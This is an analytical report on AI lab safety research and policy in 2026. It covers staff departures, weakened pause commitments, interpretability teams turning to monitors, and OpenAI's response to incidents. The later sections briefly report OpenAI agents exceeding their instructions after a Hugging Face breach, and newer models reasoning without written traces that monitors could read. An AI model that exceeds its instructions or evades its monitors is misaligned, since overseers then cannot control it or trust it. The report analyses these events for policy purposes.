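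Safety researchers at AI companies seem freer to voice opinions than to publish results. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger while still working there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These are remarkable public statements from a senior employee, but they reveal no secrets and apply to every frontier company. A harder test would be whether a researcher could publish a serious fault in a model her employer was about to release.

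### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

In September 2024, OpenAI created a second team with "alignment" in its name, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved all seven members to other jobs, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that February. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

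OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch. It had described the team's purpose as keeping its AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). If the team mostly promoted the mission, it may have done little safety research in the sense used here. OpenAI had made no well-known pledge of computing power to the team, and the team's leader stayed at the company. Closing the team is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against safety research.

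Andrea Vallone's departure from OpenAI for Anthropic the month before may be more revealing. Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in mental distress. Two people familiar with the matter told The Irish Times that OpenAI had given Vallone the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. Commercial pressure may do little to protect these users, because people who are too attached to a chatbot are unlikely to complain or switch to a rival.

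### Anthropic's promises

Leike, Schulman and Vallone all joined Anthropic, which has hired heavily for safety research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. If researchers' motives can protect safety work from competition at any company, they are most likely to do so at Anthropic.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In Gan's race model, one cautious company reduces risk much less than a common rule would, and Anthropic's leaders may reasonably have thought the gain too small to justify falling behind less careful rivals. But sceptics would have predicted the same decision, and employing many people who worried about AI did not prevent it.

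Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes a letter in which Sharma wrote of repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, so the letter is not evidence about the pause commitments in particular.

Anthropic has kept at least one of its newer promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, dated 19 February 2026, to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, after comparing the two on its safeguards against biological weapons. The result is useful, but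 Anthropic wrote the goal, judged the result and can change its goals when it likes. Keeping this promise also required far less sacrifice than a pause would have.

Axios reports that reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Four companies did not answer the accompanying survey. The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so other experts might have given higher grades. The finding about promises is less open to dispute because anyone can compare the companies' old and new policies.

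Four companies with different leaders and cultures made much the same change, so the most likely cause is something they share, such as competition. They may also all have discovered that their original thresholds were badly chosen, but then they could have written better ones and kept the promise to stop.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain fully how models work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

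Management may have influenced this shift. Anthropic had to explain its models' misbehaviour to the public, and the team has put a lot of effort into investigating it. An eighteen-month horizon also suits a business. A monitor that catches misbehaviour is easier to measure and reward than a deeper understanding of neural networks, so the multitask problem would push researchers in the same direction.

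Lindsey's explanation is that the evidence had changed. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. The need for these tools has also grown, because companies have relied on reading the reasoning that models write down, and newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing it down.

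Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress on them. Two teams with different managers reached the same view, which makes Lindsey's explanation more believable, although their employers face the same competitors. University groups and nonprofits would be a better test because they have no product to support. If they also give up on full explanations, the approach was probably failing, but if they continue and succeed, the companies may have pushed their researchers to stop too early.

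A company can change what kind of safety work it does without losing any safety researchers, so a headcount would not show the change. Donors who still think a full understanding of models is worth pursuing now have more reason to fund it elsewhere.

### What OpenAI changed after the 2026 incidents

After the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, there were other incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions. Over the next four months, the company responded much faster than it had to requests from its safety researchers.

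| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and still had its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
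| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | Described new safeguards, including training without live internet access and a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company prioritised safety and alignment projects when it began moving work into more secure systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety, though OpenAI's announcement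 did not give a number of people or chips.

It did report that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That figure applies only to monitored work, so it is different from the 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised to Superalignment. If a quarter of the company's computing power went to running monitored models, the monitors would need about 5 per cent of the total, which is still more than Superalignment reportedly got.

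Safety cases may prove the more lasting change. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on safety cases. For a training run, the developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet and support this with evidence such as the network's design, the results of attempts to break out of it, and a tested plan for stopping the run. A reviewer would then look for gaps in the argument and evidence.

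OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

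### Incidents compared with incentives

The incidents seem to have changed OpenAI's priorities more than researchers' incentives did. Superalignment had famous leaders, a public pledge and motivated staff, but in ten months it could not get the chips it asked for. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI learned at about the same time that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had to slow the model's development under its own Preparedness Framework. So part of the slowdown came from a rule that OpenAI wrote before the incident and might have followed anyway.

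What OpenAI could do also depended on earlier safety research. Its new monitoring system reads models' written reasoning and inspects their internal activity, two methods that researchers had worked on for years. Managers can be persuaded to pay for monitoring after an incident, but their staff can't develop the methods in two weeks. Funders who support research that no company wants yet may be paying for the methods that companies will need after the next incident.

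Researchers may also have more influence after an incident. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders cannot know whether managers would have listened to the same concerns a year earlier.

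OpenAI's larger ambitions changed much less than its security. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki hopes automated research will help solve alignment, and says OpenAI focuses on it partly because there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other companies but that rivals could refuse, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

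Most of the new spending went on containing and monitoring models, which protects OpenAI from further embarrassment as well as everyone else from harm. An incident is less likely to lead to funding for research on problems that have not caused trouble yet.

Safety cases could still give researchers more power than they had in 2023. If no large training run can continue without a safety case, a shortage of people who can write and check them will delay the company's next model, and managers will have a commercial reason to hire more. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much companies can trust their monitoring. But OpenAI wrote the requirement and can waive it, and it may be tempted to do so the first time a safety case delays a model while a competitor is ahead.
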